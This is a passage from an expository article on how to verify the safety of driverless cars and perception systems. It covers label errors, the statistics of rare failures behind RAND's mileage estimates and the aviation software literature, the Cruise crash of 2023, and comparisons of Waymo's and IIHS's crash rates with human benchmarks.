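| Visible objects without an original label | 41.5% | 11.1% |
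| Visible objects still without a label after relabelling | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Clear cases, as a share of the original labels: | | |
| – missing object | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| – badly placed box | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| – wrong class | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The 41.5% figure overstates how careless KITTI's original labellers were, because it includes objects in regions they had deliberately marked as "don't care". The clear cases are a fairer measure because they cover only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new labellers largely agreed. Even so, an error rate of 2% to 4% is hundreds of times the failure rate that the monitor's requirement permits, so labels of this quality could not support a verdict without extensive rechecking.

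An earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), found 1,567 pedestrians in KITTI images where the original labels marked only 896. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports label errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a dataset published by Lyft. Some of the vehicles missing from the labels were close to the car and plainly visible. Box placement also matters. A practitioner quoted in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) warned that underestimating an object's size causes trouble in collision avoidance.

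Better labels can raise or lower a detector's score. Penquitt and colleagues scored a standard detector, YOLOv8-L, from 0 to 100 on how well it found and located objects. With the new labels, its score fell from 74.7 to 26.7 on KITTI but rose from 38.1 to 44.4 on Cityscapes. They report that the ranking of detectors stayed largely stable, although on KITTI the detector in fourth place moved to first. So flawed labels may still be good enough for choosing the better of two detectors, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a detector meets a fixed pass mark.

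### Labels made by a similar model

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that human labels cost roughly €0.78 to €22.50 an image at 2019 German wages, or about €39,000 to €1.1 million for 50,000 images. Many teams therefore have another model produce the labels, but that model may make the same mistakes as the system under test.

Wu, Gonzales Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Indoor Frame-Wise Lidar Semantic Segmentation*, measured the effect on a system that sorts the points of indoor laser scans into walls, floors and other categories. They had trained it on labels from an image model. It scored 56.5% against labels from the same image model and 35.8% against human labels. Shared mistakes account for only part of this 21-point gap, because the two sets of labels also defined one category differently. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately wrong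 labels, in which models still appeared to perform well with up to a quarter of the labels wrong, as long as the training and validation data contained the same errors.

Using a separately trained model as the labeller helps only to a limited extent, because it can still make many of the same errors as the system. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different data and designs on small image-recognition tasks, and the errors of even the most dissimilar networks had a correlation of about 0.6. Suppose a system and its labeller each get 1% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, with that correlation. The labeller then makes the same error in about 60% of the cases the system gets wrong, so those failures are not recorded. The labeller's other errors add about as many false failures as there are real failures still recorded. The recorded failure rate is about 0.8%, close enough to the true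 1% to look trustworthy, but half of the recorded failures are false.

Software can also search for bad labels. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) recommends this, with the team then correcting the flagged cases by hand or excluding them. Correcting is safer, because the flagged cases are often difficult and excluding them makes the test easier. In tests by Penquitt and colleagues, the best method found only 62% of the label errors in KITTI and 44% of those in Cityscapes, and only 28% of the cases it flagged in Cityscapes were real errors.

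### Failures that nobody notices

Some logs record a failure only when the system reports one. Yang and colleagues tested how reliable such reports are, using 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. Because they had no ground truth for whether the lane markings were hard to see, they compared three imperfect signals: the dashboard status, the confidence of a second camera system viewing the same road, and the driver's steering. They then used a statistical model to estimate how often each signal was right, based on the pattern of agreement among the three.

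By this estimate, the status read "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to see (95% interval 34% to 62%). It also gave many false alarms, since only 30% of its "not detected" reports fell in such seconds. In half of the many episodes in which the second camera had low confidence for at least two seconds, the status never changed. This share was 10% for Honda, which had only one model in the study, and at least 50% for the other two manufacturers. When the status failed to report that the markings were hard to see and the driver was not steering, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane.

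The estimate assumes that the three signals err independently for a given state of the markings. Two cameras facing the same low sun may well fail together, and then the status probably catches even less than 47% of the bad seconds. An assessor who took the car's own reports as the failure count would have missed more than half of the bad seconds and counted many good ones as bad. Someone therefore has to apply the ground-truth rule to the manoeuvres the safety monitor allowed, including those that ended without an alarm or a collision.

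### Choices made after the results

An assessor can reach a favourable verdict from accurate data by choosing the question after seeing the results. Suppose a monitor's true failure rate is exactly at the limit. It then has about a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence by luck. If the team divides the log into 20 independent slices and the monitor is at the limit in all of them, it has about a 64% chance of passing in at least one. The team could then report only that slice, and the report would look like sound evidence.

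A team's choice of definitions can also change the result. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* counts label errors in KITTI equal to between 4% and 76% of the original pedestrian labels, depending on how large an object had to be and how many labellers had to agree. A team can also keep testing until the bound happens to fall below the pass mark, and then stop.

Sometimes a late change is reasonable. If both misses happened above 14 metres per second, the developer may decide to limit the car to lower speeds. Because the developer based that limit on the old log, the team needs new test drives at the lower speeds, and it needs to write down the slice, the pass mark and the test length before they start.

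## How much testing a rare-event requirement needs

The length of a test depends mainly on how low the allowed failure rate is. A team might check a limit of 1 failure in 100 trials in an afternoon, but checking a limit based on the death rate of human drivers could take a test fleet decades.

### Tests without a failure

The shortest test that can support a requirement is one in which nothing fails. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the other trials. Its chance of completing $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is the highest rate the requirement permits, the assessor wants this chance to be small, because a system at the limit or worse should rarely pass. For a confidence level $C$ the chance may be at most $1-C$, which gives a minimum test length of

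$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln(0.05)$ is close to $-3$. The test therefore needs about $3/p$ trials at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Permitted failure rate | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 69 trials | 299 trials | 459 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 trials | 6,932 trials | 29,956 trials | 46,050 trials |
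| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 64 million miles | 275 million miles | 422 million miles |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 690 million hours | 3.0 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

The death rate in the table is the 2013 US figure given by Kalra and Paddock in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. They mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, a component that fails exactly as often as the limit allows has an even chance of passing.

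A detector would have to spot about 30,000 pedestrians in a row without a miss to support a requirement that it miss at most 1 in 10,000. A few cars in a busy city could encounter that many fairly quickly, but someone would have to supply the ground truth for each one. A single unit would have to run day and night for about 342,000 years without a failure to support a limit of one failure per billion hours.

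Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. The confidence level is easily misread as the probability that the system meets the limit, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

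### When a failure occurs

If one failure occurs, the team needs a longer test to support the same claim. For large $n$ and small $p$, the chance of at most one failure is $e^{-np}(1+np)$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 4.7. So one failure raises the required testing from about $3/p$ to $4.7/p$, or from 275 million to 435 million miles for the death rate. Two failures raise it to $6.3/p$ and four to $9.2/p$.

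A test plan has to state beforehand how many failures it allows. If a team plans for no failures but keeps driving to $4.7/p$ when one occurs, the system gets two chances to pass, and a system exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A short test will also reject many good systems. A car twice as safe as required, with a failure rate of $p/2$, will average 1.5 failures over $3/p$ miles and has only about a 22% chance of having none. Even a car ten times as safe as required fails this test about a quarter of the time.

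The power of a test is the chance that a system of a given quality passes it. To give the twice-as-safe car an 80% chance, the team would need a test of about $19/p$ that allows up to 12 failures. For the death rate, that is 1.8 billion miles, more than six times the failure-free minimum. A developer who can run only the minimum is relying on luck to see no failures, and a single failure in such a test is weak evidence that the car is worse than the limit.

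### The RAND estimates

Kalra and Paddock asked three questions about automated cars. How many miles would a fleet have to drive without a failure to show that its failure rate is no higher than the human rate? How many miles would it take to estimate the fleet's failure rate to within 20%? And how many would it take to show that the fleet is safer than human drivers, if its true failure rate is 20% lower than theirs? They answered each question for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes, using US rates for 2013 and 95% confidence.

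| Human rate per 100 million miles | No worse than humans, with no failures | Rate measured to within 20% | Shown to be safer, if truly 20% safer (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
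| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The times in years are for a fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, at an average of 25 miles per hour, which comes to 21.9 million miles a year. In 2016, no known fleet was that large. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015. Driverless fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, so they can cover the required miles in fewer years. At the same speed and hours, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, but 11 billion miles would still take them about 17 years.

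To measure a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a team has to observe about 96 failures, since $(1.96/0.2)^2$ is about 96. If the failures are deaths and they occur as often as they do with human drivers, this takes 8.8 billion miles. Nobody could run such a test before release, because about 96 people would die during it.

For the comparison with human drivers, Kalra and Paddock use

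$$n=\lambda_a\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_h-\lambda_a}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda_h$ is the human rate and $\lambda_a$ the rate of the automated fleet. The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Without the 0.842, the answer would be 5 billion miles, but a fleet that really was 20% safer would then have only an even chance of showing it. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. For a fleet that is 5% safer, the formula gives 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

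The formula uses an approximation that works well only when the test is likely to contain about 30 or more failures. For a fleet with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, it gives about 70 million miles, which is too low, because even a test with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation for that fleet gives about 435 million miles, with one death allowed. Driving that far would still take 100 cars about 20 years, which supports the paper's conclusion that test driving alone can't demonstrate a low death rate before release.

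Kalra and Paddock regard their estimates as optimistic because they treat the human rate as exactly known, and allowing for uncertainty in that rate would add more miles. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and one study they cite suggests that reported figures may miss 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries. They also note that fewer miles would be needed if society accepted cars that everyone expected to be better than human drivers but that might be slightly worse, because the test would then only have to rule out a larger shortfall.

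### The same problem in aviation

Engineers had met this problem in aircraft software more than 20 years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

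They then tried two ways around the problem. The first was to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

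The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But developers have to show that the failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions written to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A practicable test also cannot rule out shared failures at the rates that matter. If they occurred once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably contain none.

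Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no information about the failure rate, and the system then runs for a time $t_0$ without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

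After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours takes a billion hours of failure-free testing, unless other strong evidence supports the claim.

A requirement of one failure per billion hours is reasonable for a critical aircraft system, though it can look absurdly cautious. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

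In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini said others had wrongly attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that judges whether results are correct could be trusted.

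Systems that seldom act gain the most from fast testing, because the number of trials matters more than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to reach the first expected failure at the aviation target. A system that receives ten inputs a second, which is much closer to how driving software works, would need over a million years.

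### Objections to the mileage argument

An article on the website Driverless Future calls RAND's conclusion untenable. One of its objections is that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver. This objection is correct, but counting crashes makes the test longer. There were about 8% fewer fatal crashes than deaths in 2015, so the target rate is lower and the minimum number of failure-free miles rises to 291 million by the article's figures. The article also suggests comparing the cars with sober, attentive drivers, which would lengthen the test further.

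A more serious objection is that a car that is better than human drivers at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, so an assessor can learn a good deal from the crash rate after a million or two miles. This is reasonable, and RAND's own table shows that crash and injury rates take far fewer miles to test. But estimating the death rate from the crash rate requires knowing the ratio of crashes to deaths. In the US figures for 2013, there were about 174 reported crashes for each death. An automated fleet may have quite a different ratio, since it may avoid most minor crashes yet mishandle a few severe situations, and nobody can measure its ratio directly until people have died.

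Driverless Future is right that miles are a crude unit. About a quarter of US driving in 2015 took place on interstate highways, but only about 12% of fatal accidents did. A fleet that drove only on interstates, exactly as safely as humans do there, would have about half the average death rate. It would pass a failure-free test against the national average about 24% of the time instead of 5%. Counting hours or junctions might be fairer, but fatal crashes would still be rare.

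The objection that developers keep improving the software is the hardest to assess. When one car fails, the developer can correct the fault in every car or ground the whole fleet. Zhao and colleagues also criticise the RAND analysis for assuming a constant failure rate, and for ignoring prior confidence, which can shorten a test when it is strong and justified. But an update doesn't automatically make the earlier miles count for more. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm it could do. A team can be sure that a fix hasn't introduced one only after another long run.

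Fixes also bring smaller gains as testing continues, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Being able to ground a fleet limits the harm after a failure is found, which is a good reason to release cars gradually, but it doesn't show beforehand that the death rate is low.

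Zhao and colleagues describe one case in which miles driven with older software might still count. If a separate, simpler safety system prevents most accidents, and nobody changes it, the car's overall reliability may stay roughly constant while the driving software improves. They offer this only as a first approximation, because new driving software also changes which dangerous situations the safety system must handle.

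### Trials that are not independent

All these test lengths assume independent trials, which neighbouring video frames are not. Survey statisticians correct for clusters of related trials with the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)r$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each cluster and $r$ is the correlation between two trials from the same cluster. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth.

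Suppose a detector makes no errors in 300,000 frames, which come from 3,000 clips of 100 frames each, and the correlation within a clip is 0.5. The design effect is 50.5, so the frames give about as much information as 5,900 independent ones. If the assessor treated the frames as independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 100,000. With the correction, it is about 1 in 2,000, which is too high to show that the detector meets a requirement of 1 in 10,000.

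A faster camera would hardly help. Recording ten times as many frames from the same clips would give the team three million frames, equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones. Recording new clips helps much more. At the same clip length and correlation, testing the requirement of 1 in 10,000 takes about 15,000 clips. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of frames when clips are long. At $r=0.01$, the original 300,000 frames are equivalent to only about 151,000 independent ones.

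The correction is rough when a test has no failures. The team can't estimate from such a test how strongly failures cluster, so it has to take $r$ from an earlier test or a similar system. The formula also describes how clustering affects the precision of a measured rate, whereas the chance of seeing no failures depends on the pattern of failures within a clip. The correction is about right if a difficult clip produces errors in half its frames. For some other patterns with the same correlation, the frames would provide more evidence than the correction implies.

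Test miles can also be correlated. When a hundred cars with the same software drive through the same fog, they meet one difficulty, perhaps a hundred times. Zhao and colleagues think that treating miles as independent is often an acceptable approximation, but the approximation is harder to accept when a fleet works in a single city and all its cars share the same faults.

### Rare events and unforeseen ones

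If a team can describe a rare event, it can stage the event instead of waiting for it. For example, it can park a school bus with a broken lamp on a test track and have the car approach it 299 times without a failure, which is enough to support a failure limit of 1 in 100 for such buses under the track's conditions. The team then needs field records mainly to estimate how often cars meet such a bus. It can't stage kinds of events that nobody has imagined, so it has to wait for those to occur.

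Unforeseen hazards may be numerous even if each is very rare. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles. In a million-mile test, the car would meet about ten, almost certainly all different. If the developer fixed all ten perfectly, 990 would remain, and the car would meet an unforeseen hazard only 1% less often. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar pattern in large software systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

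A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind from the share of past surprises whose kind has occurred only once. If ten past surprises were all of different kinds, nearly every later surprise will probably be of a new kind too. A developer who keeps meeting the same few problems has better reason to think the list of problems is nearly complete.

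Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider it infeasible to test a learned component on data covering every real situation. They propose searching systematically for test images that expose known types of defect, and using a monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs while the system is in use. This division of work is sensible, but the monitor also has to recognise situations its designers did not expect.

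A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how difficult that can be. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs it from investigation reports commissioned by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that operated the driverless car. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian, who then entered the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

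According to Cruise's summary of the technical findings, the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, mainly over what the company had told regulators, and Cruise recalled and changed the software in November.

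Earlier mileage could provide little evidence about this failure because the car's response mattered only after an unusual chain of events. If a person ends up under a car in this way once in 100 million miles, a fleet that has driven 5 million miles has a 95% chance of never having encountered the situation. A clean record therefore barely helps to distinguish a fleet that would drag the person every time from one that would always stay still. Without that assumed frequency, 5 million clean miles would show only that such draggings happen less often than about once in 1.7 million miles.

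It is debatable whether anyone could have foreseen the collision. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that cars must expect dangers created by other drivers, and that an attentive human would have stopped to find out what had happened. Cruise also described the first impact as unavoidable, but according to the technical report, as cited by Koopman, the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

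The car had one safeguard that worked without recognising the situation. Its wheels were slipping because of the person trapped underneath, and the software detected this and stopped the car. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. He argues that, after probably hitting a pedestrian it could no longer track, the car should not have moved again without approval from the remote operators. A team could test such a rule on a test track with a dummy, without predicting how a person might end up under the car.

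## What the records of driverless fleets show

Waymo's taxis have produced the largest public record of driving without a human driver. Waymo's Safety Impact page reports 271 million driverless miles in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. It compares the fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. The taxis have had far fewer injury crashes than the human rate predicts, and the difference is now statistically significant. The fleet has not yet driven enough miles to establish how its death rate compares. A crash count can also miss a failure to meet a requirement if that failure rarely causes a crash.

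### The peer-reviewed comparisons

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. Three quarters of those miles were in Phoenix and nearly all the rest in San Francisco. The researchers work for Waymo, and *Traffic Injury Prevention* later published the study after peer review.

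The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports that operators have had to file since 2021 under the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For the human benchmark, they used police records and official mileage estimates from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. About 32% of injury crashes in the United States go unreported to the police, so they raised the human injury rate accordingly.

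| Crashes at 7.1 million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.41 | 2.80 | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.49) |
| Reported to police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.78) |
| Any damage or injury | 8.8 | 9.67 | 0.91 (0.67 to 1.20) |

A ratio below 1 favours Waymo, but if the interval includes 1, the data don't establish which rate is lower. Waymo had three injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 20. With so few crashes, Waymo's true injury rate could have been anywhere from a fiftieth to half of the human rate. More human data would not have narrowed this range much. Waymo's page gives an example in which the interval hardly changes once the benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet.

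When Kusano and colleagues compared the same three crashes with the national average and did not correct for unreported crashes, the ratio rose to 0.35, with an interval of 0.05 to 1.13. So the injury result at 7 million miles was promising but depended on the local benchmark or on the correction.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, extended the work to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

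### Waymo's updates to 271 million miles

Waymo has published the later results itself, using the methods of the peer-reviewed papers. At 170 million miles, it reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark and 82% fewer with any injury. The reductions were 94% and 82% at 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026) and 95% and 82% at 271 million. Each update includes all the earlier miles and pools every software version, so the three results are not independent confirmations. Waymo sometimes changes its methods and describes the changes in release notes, such as those of September 2025.

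The counts below follow from the differences and percentages on the Safety Impact page. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes in 271 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer (79% to 85%) |
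| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer (84% to 97%) |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer (74% to 94%) |
| Head-on crash with airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | 31% fewer (68% fewer to 31% more) |

Against Waymo's benchmarks, the results for injuries, airbag deployments, pedestrians and cyclists are statistically significant, but the result for head-on crashes is not. Waymo counts 19 secondary crashes (those that result from an earlier collision) with an airbag deployment, against a benchmark of 30, and does not mark that difference as significant either.

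Waymo's advantage varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these now make up nearly half of all their injury crashes. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front by following at a safe distance, but it has much less control over whether the vehicle behind hits it.

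The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, so one more could change it substantially. In July 2026, after the period covered by the latest data, a car hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo taxi. The pedestrian was seriously injured, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo's method classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, whoever caused it, so this crash would normally raise the count from three to four.

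### A second method from an insurers' institute

In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, released *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). To address the reporting problem, they removed from the driverless record the crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported.

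The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from all operators between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those with a person driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the operator's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%.

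Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of the 159 crashes, over almost exactly 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a ratio of 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40). Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), or 81% lower. Seven further Waymo crashes had unknown severity. If every crash of unknown severity on both sides had caused an injury, Waymo's rate would still be about 75% lower.

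The main result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, and at the human rate they would have had about 203. Counting all 372 would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human one, while counting only the 25 clear cases would make it 88% lower. The rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly left out 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they excluded, which is unlikely. Across all operators, the federal data list police involvement for 16% of the excluded crashes. Adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

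The results by city are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but this is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Crashes with cyclists were also too few to interpret. There were three, and the human rate predicts between two and three. Later Waymo data cover far more miles and favour the company both in Austin and on crashes with cyclists, but the comparison uses Waymo's own benchmark.

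The benchmark may partly explain why the rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo drove mostly within the city, but the institute's human data cover a wider urban area that includes Oakland. The institute puts the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo puts it at 6.7, because its figure covers the county, gives more weight to the busy streets where Waymo drives most, and includes the correction for unreported crashes. The institute also counts far fewer Waymo crashes as injury crashes, so the two methods give similar overall percentages from very different rates.

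This agreement is reassuring about the methods, but the two studies aren't fully independent. The institute studied much the same miles and crashes as the 56.7-million-mile paper, and it relied on Waymo for the mileage and most of the crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers and others on a checklist for such studies.

### How a human benchmark can mislead

#### Unreported crashes

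Minor crashes are the hardest to compare. Until June 2025, driverless operators had to report almost any contact, while human drivers mostly report crashes that cause an injury or substantial damage, and often don't report even those. This difference in reporting can reverse the result of a comparison. As Kusano and colleagues describe it, Cummings (2024) compared all of Waymo's reported crashes with human crashes known to the police, and concluded that Waymo's crash rate was four times the human rate.

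Researchers have tried several ways to estimate how often human drivers have minor crashes in San Francisco, with very different results.

| Source of the human rate in San Francisco | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Police records, corrected for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 57% higher |
| Reports by ride-hailing companies to a state regulator | 15.5 | 9% lower |
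| Recordings from instrumented ride-hailing cars | 64.9 | 70% lower |

The highest rate probably overstates human crashes, since researchers who watch recordings also count events such as hitting a kerb without damage. The lowest may understate them, because California drivers seem to report fewer minor crashes than the national correction assumes. The middle row comes from *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), and nobody knows exactly how serious a crash had to be before the ride-hailing companies were required to report it. Kusano and colleagues call their results for minor crashes inconclusive.

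The problem is smaller for injuries. The correction multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47. Without it, Waymo's advantage at 271 million miles would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons are probably slightly biased against its cars.

#### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Using the wrong unit for human crashes can make a driverless fleet's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to human drivers. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record covers only its own vehicles and miles, so it should be compared with the second rate, crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

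#### Roads, speeds and hours

Crash rates vary so much from place to place that a national average is a poor benchmark. Waymo divides each urban area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its cars drive there. This method cannot adjust for night driving, when crash rates are higher, because official figures for human mileage are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If Waymo also drives more at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

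Differences in road speed may instead bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study occurred on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of human crashes. Missing speed limits in the human data explain some of that gap, but a fleet that keeps to slow streets should have fewer severe crashes however well it drives. Both studies leave out freeways, where Waymo still had few driverless miles, and neither Waymo's results nor its benchmarks include much driving in snow. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

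#### The average driver and the attentive one

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right one for asking whether replacing current driving with Waymo's cars would reduce crashes. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober professional driver needs a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute comes from insurance claims. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models. Better safety equipment in newer cars therefore explains little of the difference between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones, but the comparison doesn't isolate attentive drivers.

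Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver to judge individual crashes. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and the company calculated that a human driver would have struck the child at 14, as Semafor reported in *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Even if the model's reaction times are accurate, it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles per hour at that point in a school zone. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation into the crash.

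#### Empty cars and fault

Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty car. Only six of those 31 caused more than property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 with someone inside. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied, have fallen by a similar amount. This is a good reply, but empty cars still explain part of the reduction in injuries. The benefit to the public also depends on how many miles the cars drive empty, because extra traffic adds risk.

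None of the crash-rate comparisons accounts for fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined reports on 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined an earlier set of 45 serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly attributable to Waymo began when a front wheel came off a car in Austin. Such a crash should count when assessing whether the taxi service meets its requirements, though it might not count when assessing only the driving software.

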